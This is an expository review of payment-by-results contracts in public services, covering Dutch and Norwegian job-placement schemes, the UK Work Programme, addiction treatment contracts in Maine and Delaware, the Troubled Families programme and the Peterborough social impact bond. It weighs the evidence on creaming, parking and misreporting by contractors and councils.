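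Pay rose in proportion to the number of clients placed, but each client's case still had a threshold. The cabinet wanted jobs that lasted six months, and making pay wholly dependent on placements increased only jobs with contracts of six to 12 months. Firms had little financial reason to look for longer contracts.

### A randomised test in Norway

A later Norwegian trial avoided the problem of non-random contracts by assigning jobseekers to payment schemes by lottery. *Performance Pay for Private Program Providers and Impact on Participants* (Hernæs, 2025) covers 4,898 jobseekers who entered the trial between 2018 and 2021. For one group, firms received 20% of the price for an initial assessment and plan, 40% when the jobseeker got a job and 40% when the jobseeker kept it. For the other group, firms charged by the hour.

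After a year, employment and earnings were almost the same in the two groups. Hernæs writes that the trial rules out employment effects larger than one percentage point, but the standard error for having any earnings is 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −3.6 to +2.7 points, which includes the overall Dutch estimate of +2.1. The Norwegian result makes a large benefit unlikely but is consistent with a small one.

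There was also a hint of creaming in the trial. People with reduced work capacity were less likely to take part if the lottery sent them to a firm on outcome pay, and interviewees mentioned that such clients might not manage the half-time job that triggered payment. Hernæs found no sign that outcome pay helped some kinds of client more than others. Outcome pay seemed cheaper, at about €467 per participant per month compared with €640, although some firms had bid too optimistically and would have needed higher prices next time.

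### The Dutch retreat from full payment

The Dutch agency had begun to soften its terms before the study appeared. Under UWV's *Besluit beoordelingskader individuele reïntegratieovereenkomst 2005* (2005), clients could choose a firm and agree an individual plan with it, usually costing up to €5,000. The agency paid half for effort and half for a placement, but for clients it rated very hard to place, it reduced the firm's risk by paying 80% for effort and only 20% for the result. By 2006, three-quarters of new contracts for unemployed people were individual ones, according to *Evaluatie aanbesteding UWV 2001-2005* (Brenninkmeijer, Wevers and colleagues, 2006).

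In 2007 the agency resumed serving clients with good prospects itself and left the harder ones to private firms. Koning and Heinrich thought this might be the wrong way round, since making pay wholly dependent on placements had worked best for easy clients. They suggested reducing the firms' risk or taking the hard clients back in-house. Two years later UWV (2009) opened its market to every firm that met its entry requirements, guaranteed none of them any work and let clients' choices guide its purchases.

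Only 20% of the price now depends on results. Since January 2026, UWV's *Dossier Financiële Afspraken* has set a standard rate of €99 an hour for its main job-finding service. A firm that completes the agreed activities receives 80% of the price even if the client finds no work. To earn the rest, it must prove the placement, normally with a statement signed by the employer and the client that the client has actually worked for three months.

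## The UK Work Programme: higher prices for harder clients

The Dutch benefit agency kept contracts that guaranteed half the fee for the clients it rated hardest to place. In the Work Programme, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions instead paid mainly for results, even when clients were ill or disabled, and offered contractors more money for the groups it thought harder to place. The programme took in nearly 2 million people between June 2011 and March 2017 and cost about £2.9 billion. One of its stated aims was to reduce the parking that officials had seen in earlier schemes.

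### Three payments and nine prices

The department divided Great Britain into 18 areas and hired two or three large organisations, mostly private firms, as "prime contractors" in each. The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014) counts 40 contracts with 18 prime contractors, and about 700 subcontractors. Jobcentres usually referred people after nine to 12 months on benefits and picked the prime contractor at random. A prime contractor therefore could not choose its clients, but it had two years to work with each and could decide almost entirely for itself what help to give.

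The department paid contractors a small fee for each client they took on, but phased this fee out by 2014. It paid a larger sum once the client had worked for six months in total, or three months in some harder groups, and a further sum for every four weeks the client stayed in work after that. It sorted clients into nine groups, mainly by the benefit they claimed, and set a maximum price for each group.

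The table compares one of the cheapest groups with the most expensive, people who had previously claimed Incapacity Benefit (an older benefit for people too ill to work). The totals come from *Support for All in the UK Work Programme?* (Rees, Whitworth and Carter, 2014). The National Audit Office gives the same prices without the joining fee.

| | Jobseeker aged 18 to 24 | Former Incapacity Benefit claimant |
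|---|---|---|
| Joining fee | £400 | £600 |
| Time in work before the first job payment | 6 months | 3 months |
| Further payments, one for every four weeks in work | Up to 13 | Up to 26 |
| Maximum for all job payments | £3,410 | £13,120 |
| Maximum total | £3,810 | £13,720 |

The contractor received the full £13,720 only if the client worked for about 27 months.

Most of the evidence concerns two other groups. The largest group was jobseekers aged 25 and over, for whom providers could earn up to £3,995 each, excluding the joining fee. The main harder group was new claimants of Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work, for whom providers could earn up to £5,900 each.

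The department expected payments for results to make up 80% of its spending over the life of the programme. By March 2014 they made up 61%, partly because contractors collected the joining fees early and partly because clients had found fewer lasting jobs than planned.

### How contractors treated hard clients

Rees and colleagues interviewed eight people with an overview of the industry, four prime contractors and 14 subcontractors in two parts of England. The subcontractor quoted earlier on red, amber and green ratings took part in this research and said the sorting was "done openly". Another expected that about half of its clients would not find work during their two years on the programme. It admitted to "a level of parking" that made it uncomfortable, but said it had to meet its own targets and those of the prime contractor.

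Some of what looks like parking has other causes. One subcontractor said an adviser could do little for certain clients until a drug or alcohol service had treated them. Others described advisers who did not know which specialist to send a client to. Such clients may also have gone without help, but advisers would not have learned where to send them just because the price was higher.

The interviews covered too few firms to show how common parking was, so Rees and colleagues examined the official results up to September 2013. Within the three largest price groups, disabled clients found lasting work less often than other clients, and they did worse in all 40 contracts. Younger lone parents did worse than other young clients in most contracts, but older lone parents tended to do better than other older clients.

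Rees and colleagues accept that these figures do not prove parking, since disabled people face extra barriers to work however hard a contractor tries. They also argue that well-chosen prices would have led to similar success rates in every group. Such prices would not necessarily have done so, because a contractor can have equal reason to help two clients and still find one much easier to place.

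Contractors' budgets are more direct evidence. The National Audit Office reviewed estimates for 20 contracts and found that, when they bid, contractors had planned to spend an average of £1,360 on each new Employment and Support Allowance claimant. By 2014 they planned to spend £630, less than the £870 they planned for each jobseeker aged 25 or over. The department had set a higher price for the harder group so that contractors would spend more on them.

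Contractors gave a partly innocent explanation. They said the department had started sending them people who were less ready for work, and they thought group sessions and less frequent contact suited some of these clients better.

### Why higher prices were not enough

The department based its prices on forecasts that proved far too optimistic for the harder group. The table uses the National Audit Office's figures for clients who had completed their two years. The last two rows show the maximum price multiplied by the share of clients who found lasting work.

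| | Jobseekers aged 25 and over | New Employment and Support Allowance claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum price, without joining fee | £3,995 | £5,900 |
| Share finding lasting work: department's minimum standard | 33% | 22% |
| Share finding lasting work: actual | 27% | 11% |
| Share finding lasting work: comparable earlier scheme | 26% | 12% |
| Most a contractor could expect per client at the minimum standard | £1,318 | £1,298 |
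| Most a contractor could expect per client at actual results | £1,079 | £649 |

If both groups had met the minimum standard, a client in either group would have been worth about £1,300 to a contractor. With the actual results, a client in the harder group was worth £430 less. These sums are upper limits, because many clients left their jobs before the contractor had earned every payment. Low spending on the harder group may have reduced its success rate. But the earlier scheme had achieved only about 12%, and the department later accepted that 22% was too high.

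The department set its prices by how hard each group was to place on average, rather than by the price at which contractors would break even on helping a client. So even if contractors had earned the same income per client from every group, they would not have had equal reason to help each one.

Benefit type was also a poor guide to how hard clients were to help. One contractor told Rees and colleagues about a client on ordinary unemployment benefit who carried a mirror in his pocket to ward off evil spirits. But contractors thought that some former Incapacity Benefit claimants, the group with the highest price, needed relatively little help.

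Carter and Whitworth measured this problem with a national household survey. They identified 528 people who matched the rules for four of the main price groups and followed them for about a year, during which 18% found lasting work. Price group was almost useless for predicting who would. A statistical model based on personal characteristics did better. About 37% of people in the top tenth of predicted chances found lasting work, compared with less than 2% in the bottom tenth. Nearly all the variation in predicted chances was within the price groups, so a contractor had good reason to sort the clients in each group again.

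Each tenth contained only about 50 people, and Carter and Whitworth tested the model on the same survey they used to build it, which probably makes it look more accurate than it is. But the survey dates from 2009 to 2011, mostly before the programme began, so the programme's contractors are very unlikely to have caused these differences by parking people.

Ministers knew that the groups were crude. Chris Grayling, then the employment minister, wanted a system that was easy to understand and left "no scope for debate and discussion". Grouping people by benefit had some merit, because a contractor would find it harder to influence which benefit someone claims than to influence an assessment of that person's needs. Carter and Whitworth suggest replacing the groups with about three price bands based on predicted chances of finding work. They acknowledge that Australia, which already used statistical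 profiles to place jobseekers in four bands, had problems with people being put in the wrong band and with gaming by contractors.

Competition for the contracts reduced the prices further. Bidders could offer to accept less than the maximum payment for a job, and Rees and colleagues report that discounting was widespread and apparently helped firms win. The size of the discounts is secret. If a firm offers a 20% discount, its help must improve a client's chances by 25% more than at full price to be worth the cost. Bidders had also forecast that 42% of jobseekers aged 25 and over and 24% of new Employment and Support Allowance claimants would find lasting work, so they had counted on income they never received, but the department still held them to their discounts.

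Minimum standards of service might still have protected hard clients, but the department let contractors write their own. They wrote 212 standards, and only four of the 18 prime contractors set different ones for different groups. When officials checked case files, they found that 46% of clients had had no contact with their contractor for two months. However, the sample included people who had already left the programme, so the figure doesn't show how many clients contractors had parked.

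### False claims and a faulty bonus

Contractors reported the jobs themselves, so the department compared every claim with benefit records and examined a sample more closely. In 2013–14, 7% of the sampled claims for the first job payment failed. The department applied each contractor's failure rate to all of that contractor's claims for the payment, which saved £21 million by March 2014.

For the later four-weekly payments, the contracts allowed the department to recover only the individual claims that had failed. A contractor that made a false claim therefore risked losing only that claim, and only if it was in the sample. The department estimated that it had lost £11 million in this way. But tax records suggested that over three-quarters of the failed claims for later payments were for people who really were in work, so most failed claims were probably honest. The department also estimated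 that contractors had never claimed for about 26,000 people who had worked long enough to qualify.

A bonus for very good performance went wrong without any gaming. The department measured performance by dividing the jobs recorded in a year by the number of clients referred that year, but many of those jobs went to people who had joined in earlier years. Suppose 30% of each year's clients find work a year after joining, and the number of new clients falls from 1,000 one year to 600 the next. The contractor records 300 jobs from the previous year's clients, so its score rises from 30% to 50% even though it is no better at finding people work.

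Referrals did fall, and the department expected to pay £31 million in bonuses across all 40 contracts in 2014–15. It estimated that it would have paid £6 million under an accurate measure. The inaccurate measure also made it harder to remove a weak contractor. When the department decided to end Newcastle College Group's contract in North Yorkshire, the group had not technically breached its performance terms, so the department had to use a voluntary break clause and negotiate the cost.

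### Less money for poorer places

The department varied its prices by type of client but not by place. Because it judged contractors on their results for a whole area, a contractor responsible for all of Scotland, for example, had a reason to concentrate on towns with plenty of jobs. Whitworth (2021), in *Spatial Creaming and Parking?*, calls this version of the problem spatial creaming and parking.

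Whitworth used official data on 1.9 million programme starts to estimate how much contractors earned per client in each local authority. In all four main price groups, they earned less in more deprived places. For three of the groups, each extra point on a deprivation index was associated with about £5 less per client. He puts the gap between the most and least deprived authorities at about £360, although £5 a point over the index's range of about 90 points would make it £450. In the fourth group, which included young people outside work and education and people who had repeatedly returned to benefits, the gap was about £800.

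Contract areas where contractors earned more on average also tended to have larger differences in earnings between their local authorities. Contractors could have produced this pattern by concentrating on the easiest places, but it could also reflect local job markets, since a town with few jobs would bring in less money even if its clients got the same help. Whitworth acknowledges that his figures cannot prove parking, and suggests studying where contractors put their offices and spent their money. He also had to use the department's published prices, because the discounts were secret.

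His data also show that for almost the whole programme, contractors earned about £600 less from each new Employment and Support Allowance claimant than from a typical jobseeker, despite the higher price set for these claimants.

### What the programme achieved

None of this shows whether the programme did any good overall. The department had introduced it everywhere at once, so researchers had no comparison group until referrals ended. In an assessment also called *The Work Programme*, Kay and Marlow (2020), who both worked for the department as analysts, compared people who reached 12 months on unemployment benefit in the last three months of referrals with people who reached that point in the next three months.

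Only 38% of the earlier group joined the programme. Jobcentre staff had decided whom to refer, so those who joined may have differed from the rest in unrecorded ways. Kay and Marlow therefore compared everyone who became eligible in each period, whether they joined or not. They matched each person in the earlier group with someone in the later group who had a similar propensity score, which is the estimated probability of belonging to the earlier group given characteristics such as age, location and past work and benefits. The two groups were already very similar, so the matching made only small corrections.

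Over two years, people in the earlier group spent an average of 17 more days in work and 26 fewer days on out-of-work benefits. If the programme affected only those who joined it, then

effect per participant = average effect on everyone eligible ÷ share who joined.

This gives 17 ÷ 0.38, or about 45 extra days in work. Kay and Marlow report 46 days, along with 70 fewer days on benefits.

The main weakness is that the two groups became eligible three months apart, and the job market or the benefit system may have changed in between. To see how much this might matter, Kay and Marlow compared other pairs of neighbouring quarters in which either both groups or neither could join the programme. The largest difference within a pair was six days in work. Allowing for a change of that size in either direction, they estimated that the programme added between 30 and 63 days in work for participants,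 so it probably helped them.

Kay and Marlow then estimated what the government gained from lower benefit spending, higher tax revenue and other savings. For each £1 spent, it recovered £1.50 within the two years they observed, with a range of £1.00 to £2.01. If the effect continued at full strength for another two years, the return would rise to £3.21. DWP's *The Work Programme Evaluation 2020*, a short summary by the department, uses the £3.21 as its main finding, although more than half of it comes from years that Kay and Marlow did not observe. Their calculation also compares the average cost per participant over the whole programme, about £1,400, with benefits estimated from one group at the very end.

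### How gaming and net benefit can coexist

The assessment included only payment group 2, the jobseekers aged 25 and over who had been on benefits for a year. Its estimate therefore does not cover the Employment and Support Allowance claimants on whom contractors had halved their planned spending. People referred in the programme's last three months made up 1.5% of payment group 2's referrals, and Kay and Marlow warn against applying the estimate to other groups or earlier years.

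It also cannot show whether contractors parked people within payment group 2, because the 46 days are an average. The average would be the same whether every participant gained 46 days or half gained 92 days and the contractors parked the rest.

The £3.21 is also not evidence that paying for results worked better than paying fees, because Kay and Marlow compared the programme with ordinary jobcentre support, not with the same services under another contract. The National Audit Office compared the programme with earlier schemes that relied less on payment by results. It found similar success rates and a saving of about 2%, but the schemes differed in many other ways.

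A programme can thus repay its cost even if its contractors neglect many clients. Suppose the government spends £1,400 on each of 100 participants, or £140,000 in total, and recovers £1.50 for every £1 within two years. It gets back £210,000, a gain of £70,000. If the contractors parked 50 of those people, the other 50 produced the whole return, an average of £4,200 each.

The average return doesn't show whether helping the parked clients as well would have paid for itself. Either way, parking them worked against the programme's aim of narrowing the gap between easier and harder clients.

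## Addiction treatment in Maine and Delaware

British officials could check a claimed job against benefit and tax records, but a payer has no comparable records of recovery from addiction, because often only the patient knows whether he is still drinking. Maine and Delaware both tied treatment providers' funding to performance but handled this problem differently. In the early 1990s Maine began to reward providers partly for how patients were doing when they left treatment, as reported by the providers themselves. From 2002 Delaware rewarded providers for filling their treatment places and keeping patients attending.

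### Maine's indicators

Maine's Office of Substance Abuse bought treatment from nonprofit organisations. Under its new contracts it judged each provider on three kinds of indicator, which Commons, McGuire and Riordan (1997) examined:

- Efficiency meant delivering the amount of service in the contract.
- Effectiveness meant how patients fared by the end of treatment, for example whether they had stopped drinking or cut down a lot.
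- The special-population indicators measured services to groups that the office considered harder to treat.

The office reviewed the figures once a year and could then improve or worsen the terms of a provider's contract, according to *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health* (Carlo, Benson and colleagues, 2020), a review of 17 American payment schemes. Good results could therefore earn a provider better terms the next year, but not a fixed payment for each recovered patient. The effectiveness figures came from forms that a clinician filled in at the start and end of treatment, so the people reporting the results worked for the organisation that gained from good ones.

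Effectiveness scores rose under the new contracts. Efficiency scores rose too, but only at agencies that depended heavily on the office for funding, as one would expect if the money caused the rise. Commons and colleagues found no effect on the special-population indicators. They called their evidence tentative and said firmer conclusions would need data on individual patients. Other researchers who used such data found reasons to doubt some of the improvement.

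### Better patients or better reports

If clinicians report more recoveries once funding depends on them, more patients may be recovering or the clinicians may be filling in the forms differently. Lu (1999), in *Separating the True Effect from Gaming in Incentive‐Based Contracts in Health Care*, developed a method for splitting the change in two:

change in reported results = true effect + change in misreporting.

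Suppose clinics report that 50% of patients are abstinent at discharge before the contract and 60% after it, while the true share rises from 45% to 48%. Only three points of the ten-point improvement are real, and the other seven come from increased overreporting. Lu applied the method to Maine and found evidence of gaming that held up in most sensitivity checks.

Lu and Ma (2006) took a more direct approach in *Financial Incentives and Gaming in Alcohol Treatment*. They compared clinicians' reports to the state with patients' medical records for about 700 courses of alcohol treatment between 1990 and 1995. A clinician can exaggerate a patient's improvement by overstating drinking at admission or understating it at discharge. For example, if the medical record shows a patient drinking on 20 days a month at admission and 12 at discharge, his drinking days fell by 40%. A clinician who reported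 25 days and then 10 would report a 60% reduction. Carlo and colleagues summarise both studies as finding that gaming increased under the contract.

Some of this was probably breach of contract. A clinician who knowingly records a false figure has lied to the payer, but one who gives a hopeful patient the benefit of the doubt has arguably done nothing wrong, and the payer can't tell the difference from the forms they fill in.

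Comparing the records may also miss some of the distortion, because staff at the same clinic wrote both sets and relied on what patients told them. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *A policy-oriented review of strategies for improving the outcomes of services* summarises a 2011 paper in which Keith Humphreys and Thomas McLellan suggest that patients may have been less candid once their answers affected their clinician's income. If a patient falsely said he had stopped drinking to help a counsellor he liked, the same error would appear in both records. Humphreys and McLellan wanted contracts to reward objective results such as urine tests, adjusted for how ill each provider's patients were. Some American methadone clinics tried a similar system, but only as feedback, with no money or reputation at stake, and there is no evidence that it changed what they did.

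### Where the most severe patients went

Shen (2003) tested whether Maine's providers also changed whom they treated, using the state's admission and discharge records for outpatient programmes from 1991 to 1995. The Office of Substance Abuse paid for some clients' treatment, and Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, paid for others'. The Medicaid clients served as the comparison group. After the new contracts began, the share of the office's clients recorded as the most severe users fell by 7%, while the share among Medicaid clients rose by 2%. The contract still clearly reduced this share among the office's clients when Shen allowed for other differences between clients.

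The comparison rules out the simplest innocent explanation, a general change in drug use or drinking in Maine, because that should have affected both groups. Misreporting is also an unlikely cause, since a clinician who wanted to show a large improvement would have exaggerated a patient's problems at admission, making the office's clients look worse. But the two shares would have moved in these same directions if clinics had begun signing up their most severe clients for Medicaid, even if they turned no one away.

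Shen concluded that the contract gave providers a reason to select less severe clients. Lu and colleagues found support in Maine for a competing explanation, that providers sent severe patients to programmes that suited them better. In their model, a provider whose income doesn't depend on results keeps patients even when its treatment is too light or too intensive for them. Once its budget depends on results, it has a reason to refer those patients elsewhere.

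Both studies could be right. Shen's figures cover only outpatient programmes, so a heavy drinker whom a clinic referred to a residential programme would count towards the fall even if he got better care there. The Medicaid comparison is fairly good evidence that the contract changed who received outpatient treatment, but not that the change did harm, because the contract gave clinics a reason to refer the office's clients whether or not the referral helped them.

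### What Delaware paid for

Delaware had tried to evaluate outcomes and failed. In 2002 it had 11 outpatient providers and a limited budget, and its officials saw little prospect of getting providers to adopt well-evidenced treatments. The Treatment Research Institute's *Re-Thinking Addiction Treatment*, a set of slides on the state's contracts, gives the new terms. Each provider's budget started at 90% of the previous year's and could rise to 106% of it if the provider met targets for how many of its places it filled and how many of its patients took an active part in treatment. The targets rose in steps, and the state audited the figures.

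Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Drug Matrix cell E2*, a guide to research on treatment systems, reports that Delaware also rewarded providers when patients completed treatment free of drugs and alcohol. That part of the contract was closer to Maine's, but most of the evidence concerns treatment places and attendance.

An auditor can check attendance against sign-in sheets and appointment books much more easily than she can check whether someone drank last weekend. Each of the two main measures also limits gaming of the other. For example, a clinic might have 100 places and 80 patients, 56 of whom attend as often as the contract requires.

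| | Honest records | Keeps absent patients on its books | Discharges poor attenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients enrolled | 80 | 95 | 70 |
| Patients attending as required | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Places filled | 80% | 95% | 70% |
| Patients taking an active part | 70% | 59% | 80% |

Each trick raises one figure and lowers the other. To raise both, the clinic has to make treatment easier to attend or choose patients who would attend anyway. It could also make the sessions shorter or less demanding, and neither measure would show it. This is the multitask problem again, since the contract paid for patients' attendance and not for what the counsellor did with them.

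Delaware let providers choose their own methods. According to the Treatment Research Institute, the providers began with ordinary business improvements, then introduced bonuses for teams or individual counsellors. Five programmes trained staff in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps patients find their own reasons to change, and in a short therapy based on it. Officials had thought providers couldn't or wouldn't adopt such methods, but these five did so once unfilled places cost them money.

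### Fuller clinics and the same kind of patient

*Improving public addiction treatment through performance contracting* (McLellan, Kemp and colleagues, 2008) followed the programmes from 2001 to 2006. On average, the share of places in use rose from 54% to 95%, and the share of patients who met the participation requirements rose from 53% to 70%. Multiplying these averages suggests that the number of patients meeting the requirements rose from about 29 to about 67 per 100 places.

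One programme lost its contract in the first two years and two new ones joined, so the later averages cover a slightly different set of providers. This can't account for the improvement, because even if the lost programme had been empty and both new ones full, a simple average would have risen only from 54% to about 66%.

McLellan and colleagues also checked whether providers had reached these figures by taking easier patients, and found no notable change in the patient population. Carlo and colleagues write that patients in the same study appeared to become more severely ill over the period. Neither account shows much sign of the shift towards easier patients that Shen found in Maine. One likely reason is that Delaware's clinics began with nearly half their places empty and needed patients too much to be selective. That need would weaken as the clinics filled up. Averages for the whole state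 could also hide a change at one or two clinics.

The study has other weaknesses. Every Delaware provider moved to the new terms, so the study compares the state before and after the change, without a control group. Anything else that brought in patients during those five years, such as more referrals from the courts, would appear as an effect of the contract. Jack Kemp, who co-wrote the study, was also the state official who worked on the contracts. Carlo and colleagues put the study in the lowest of their three classes of natural experiment, which is for work without regression or sensitivity checks. A 2013 study of the same contract by Stewart and others, which they put in the highest class, found shorter waits and longer stays in treatment.

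Maine's evidence isn't randomised either, although its studies had better comparisons. Nobody assigned providers to the new contracts by lottery in either state.

### Easier to check, further from recovery

Delaware paid for steps toward recovery that an auditor could verify, which left less room for manipulation than Maine's discharge forms did. This conclusion rests mainly on the design of Delaware's contracts, as no one seems to have checked its attendance figures against a second set of records, the way Lu and Ma did with Maine's drinking reports. Drug and Alcohol Findings also notes signs of a milder problem, that some services did only enough to earn the reward.

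Success on the easier measure was weaker evidence that treatment had worked, because a patient who comes every week may still be using heroin. Humphreys and McLellan, in the paper that Drug and Alcohol Findings summarises, report that hitting targets such as keeping patients in treatment for three months has at best a weak relationship to how they do later. Even completing treatment is an imperfect guide. In England, 57% of patients who left treatment free of dependence and of heroin and crack use appeared to avoid relapse over the next four years, compared with 43% of patients who did not complete treatment in this way. Patients who complete treatment may also have had better prospects from the start, so treatment may explain only part of that gap.

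Delaware met this difficulty in 2008, when it extended the approach to detoxification, a short hospital stay for withdrawing from a drug. Detoxification took a quarter of the state's treatment spending, yet few patients went on to further care, and 15% of patients came back three or more times a year. The state made 90% of the fee depend on occupancy and medically complete withdrawals. The remaining 10%, plus a bonus of $500 a patient, depended on getting people into further treatment and keeping them active in it for 30 days. The hospitals hired case managers and drove patients straight to outpatient clinics. Occupancy rose to about 98%, but the share of patients who continued in care rose only from 13% in 2007 to 15% in 2009, which the Treatment Research Institute counts as no change. It blames patients' poor health and housing, a shortage of residential places, and the fact that Delaware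 had in effect paid for referral rather than for staying in care. Carlo and colleagues cite an evaluation that found more patients moving on to outpatient care, but only 8% of the follow-up treatment episodes lasted as long as the state had intended.

Paying for something closer to recovery has not solved the problem so far. Eight English areas later tried it, using treatment and crime records so that payment did not depend only on what clinicians reported. One measure was whether a patient left treatment successfully and did not return for a year. Drug and Alcohol Findings reports that, compared with other areas, more patients stopped using drugs during treatment, but fewer completed it successfully or completed it without returning. The researchers suspected that services were keeping patients longer so that fewer would return.

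Maine changed its own contract in 2007 and moved towards Delaware's approach. *Access & Retention In Treatment*, a presentation by a state official, Frazier, describes bonuses and penalties on five measures. They were part of a project to cut waiting times and missed appointments and to keep more patients in treatment. The state now reviewed results every quarter. Two evaluations covered by Carlo and colleagues found no change in the care measures or the use of services, and the one that looked for patient selection found none. The switch to checkable steps may have ended the creaming, but it didn't reproduce Delaware's gains.

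Delaware's contract may have worked better than Maine's because so many treatment places were empty when it began, or because providers faced a 10% cut if they did nothing. We can't tell which from a comparison of only two states. Delaware had dropped the outpatient contract by 2012, according to *Performance measures for substance use disorders*, a research agenda for the field.

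## Troubled Families and Peterborough prison: who measures the result

Maine relied on clinicians to report whether their own patients had recovered. The British government took a similar risk in 2012, when it began paying local councils for each "troubled family" that the councils themselves declared "turned around". It was more careful at Peterborough prison, where investors would get their money back only if outside assessors found fewer reconvictions among released prisoners than among similar men from other prisons.

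### How councils earned the money

After the English riots of August 2011, Prime Minister David Cameron promised to turn around the country's 120,000 most troubled families by 2015. The Department for Communities and Local Government gave the job to 152 councils, with a budget of £448 million. A family qualified if it had three problems: crime or antisocial behaviour, a child missing school, and an adult on out-of-work benefits. A family with two could also qualify if, for example, it cost public services a lot of money.

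Each council had a quota of families. The national total came from an old survey of families with several disadvantages, such as low income, bad housing or a mother with mental health problems. Crime and truancy were not among these disadvantages. Day, Bryson and colleagues (2016) point out in *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* that the quotas therefore had no necessary connection with the number of families that qualified.

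The table shows what a council could claim for each family, according to the National Audit Office's *The Troubled Families programme* (2016).

| | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for taking the family on | £3,200 | £2,400 | £1,600 |
| Reward for less crime and better school attendance | £700 | £1,400 | £2,100 |
| Extra if an adult joined a work scheme | £100 | £200 | £300 |
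| Or a single reward if an adult left benefits for lasting work | £800 | £1,600 | £2,400 |

To earn the reward for crime and schooling, the council had to show whichever of three improvements applied to the family. Antisocial behaviour had to fall by 60% in six months and youth offending by a third. Each child had to have fewer than three exclusions and less than 15% unauthorised absence over three school terms. The council did not have to show that the improvement lasted after it claimed the reward.

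The department paid each council based on the council's own claims, subject to the council's internal audit. Officials spot-checked each council at least once over three years, covering at least a tenth of its claims in the round they checked. They checked 2,367 claims and found 115 invalid, or about 5%. Another 214 invalid claims emerged when officials asked the councils concerned to look again.

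Most claims, then, probably met the written rules. But the rules did not require evidence of whether a family would have improved without the programme, so an auditor who checked every claim would still not have learned this.

### A success rate of 99%

By May 2015, councils had reported success with 116,654 of the 117,910 families in their quotas, or 98.9%. About nine in ten of these successes were for crime and schooling, and the rest were for work. The department paid £253 million in fees and £125 million in rewards. The North East and the East of England each reported 100.0% success, and Manchester reported turning around all 2,385 of its families. Portes (2016), one of the programme's evaluators, complained in a personal article, *The Troubled Families Programme*, that such astonishing results had gone unchallenged.

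This is partly because the department divided successes by the quota, not by the number of families the councils had worked with. A council with a quota of 100 could take on 120 families, fail with 20 and still report complete success. The department had encouraged councils to take on extra families for this reason. Day and colleagues put the number of families in the programme by December 2014 at 129,124, which would make the success rate about 90% on the councils' own claims.

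The department also announced that the programme had saved taxpayers £1.2 billion. Seven councils had estimated what families cost public services in the year before and the year after the programme. From these estimates, the department calculated an average saving of £11,200 per family and multiplied it by 105,671. Five of the seven councils had reported average savings of less than £7,000. The National Audit Office objected that the total did not subtract the cost of the programme or the savings that would have happened anyway.

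### What the comparison group showed

Bewley, George and colleagues (2016) wrote a report for the official evaluation, also called *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme*. They obtained data from 56 councils on about a quarter of the families, and collected data on families that had just missed qualifying. They linked both groups to national records of crime, schooling, benefits and employment, and used propensity scores to match families in the programme with similar families outside it.

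The evaluators found no consistent evidence that the programme had any effect. Adults in the programme were no more likely to have a job after 12 or 18 months, and no less likely to be on benefits. A few of the several hundred comparisons showed a significant effect on offending, school absence or child welfare, but some of these effects were good and some bad, and a few would be expected by chance. A separate survey compared 495 families about nine months into the programme with 314 that were just starting. The families already in the programme felt more confident about the future, but the survey found no clear effect on work, school attendance or antisocial behaviour.

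The councils' claims and the evaluation can both be accurate, because troubled families have good and bad periods. Suppose the police record five incidents of antisocial behaviour by a family in one half-year, two in the next, then five and two again. A council that takes the family on after the first bad half-year and claims after the good one has met the test of a 60% reduction, although the family's pattern of behaviour hasn't changed. CYP Now's *Troubled Families programme 'has little impact'* reports the evaluators' conclusion that, given enough time, a council could collect full payment even if the programme had no overall effect.

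A council could collect such payments without intending to game the scheme. There is less evidence of deliberate gaming, and it comes more from people's accounts than from measurement. HuffPost UK's *Claims Government 'Turned Around' Lives Of Troubled Families Misleading, MPs Say* reports that the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for Parliament, concluded that the rewards had encouraged "perverse" behaviour and that some families had gone through the scheme too quickly.

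### The government's reply

The Department for Communities and Local Government's *The first Troubled Families Programme 2012 to 2015* (2016) gives three reasons why the evaluation might have missed a real benefit. Most of the follow-up lasted only a year, and many families were still receiving help when it ended. The councils' data were poor. Councils had also begun to use the same methods with other families, so some of the comparison group may have had similar help.

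These are reasonable objections. Bewley and colleagues say their results are not conclusive on their own, and they could not tell whether the programme had worked in some areas and done harm in others. But they had enough families to detect fairly small effects, and the survey results were consistent with theirs.

The department's answer on deadweight is weaker. The evaluators had suggested that councils had an incentive to claim for families that needed no new help. The department replied that it had paid only about 40% of the estimated cost of helping a family, and only for five-sixths of the successes. Together, these discounts reduced its payment to about a third of the cost of each success. That would have protected the department if half the successes were deadweight, but not if nearly all were, and the evaluation could not rule that out. The department also argued that persistent truants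 were unlikely to go back to school for three terms without extra support. That may be true of many families, but the evaluation included a comparison group to test this.

In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Louise Casey, who had run the programme, accepted that the evaluation could not show that the programme had caused the families' progress. The department's top official denied that the department had ever claimed a success rate of nearly 100%. The department later conceded that the phrase "turned around" had overstated the programme's success, according to Civil Service World's *Troubled Families*.

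The second phase, which began in 2015, paid councils a smaller reward and required "significant and sustained progress" on a locally agreed plan. Unlike the first evaluation, *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015 to 2020* found benefits against a matched comparison group, with smaller proportions of children in care, people with convictions or prison sentences, and people claiming unemployment benefit. Help of this kind can evidently work, so the first evaluation may have missed some benefit, but the 99% figure would still not measure its size.

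### Counting reconvictions at Peterborough

The Peterborough scheme began in September 2010 and was the world's first social impact bond, an arrangement in which private investors pay for a service and the government repays them only if it works. Social Finance, a non-profit intermediary, raised about £5 million, mostly from charities and foundations. The money paid for the One Service, which offered support to men leaving the prison after sentences of less than a year. At the time, the probation service did not supervise these men.

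*Lessons learned from the planning and early implementation* (Disley, Rubin and colleagues, 2011) describes how the planners chose the measure, which counted every occasion on which a court convicted a released man for an offence committed within a year of his release. It covered every eligible man released during the period, including those who wanted no contact with the One Service. The service therefore could not improve its result by signing up only the men who were easiest to help.

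The assessors came from the company QinetiQ and the University of Leicester. The Ministry of Justice appointed them by competitive tender with Social Finance's approval, so neither side could pick a friendly evaluator on its own. They matched each Peterborough man with ten men from other prisons who had similar propensity scores, based on factors such as age, offence, sentence and criminal record.

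The scheme had two payment thresholds. Investors would receive an early payment if any group of about 1,000 men had at least 10% fewer reconvictions than its comparison group. If no group met that threshold, investors would still be paid at the end provided the reduction across all the groups was at least 7.5%. The ministry's analysts chose these figures because smaller reductions could too easily have been due to chance. Above the threshold, the payment increased linearly with the number of reconvictions avoided, up to a cap.

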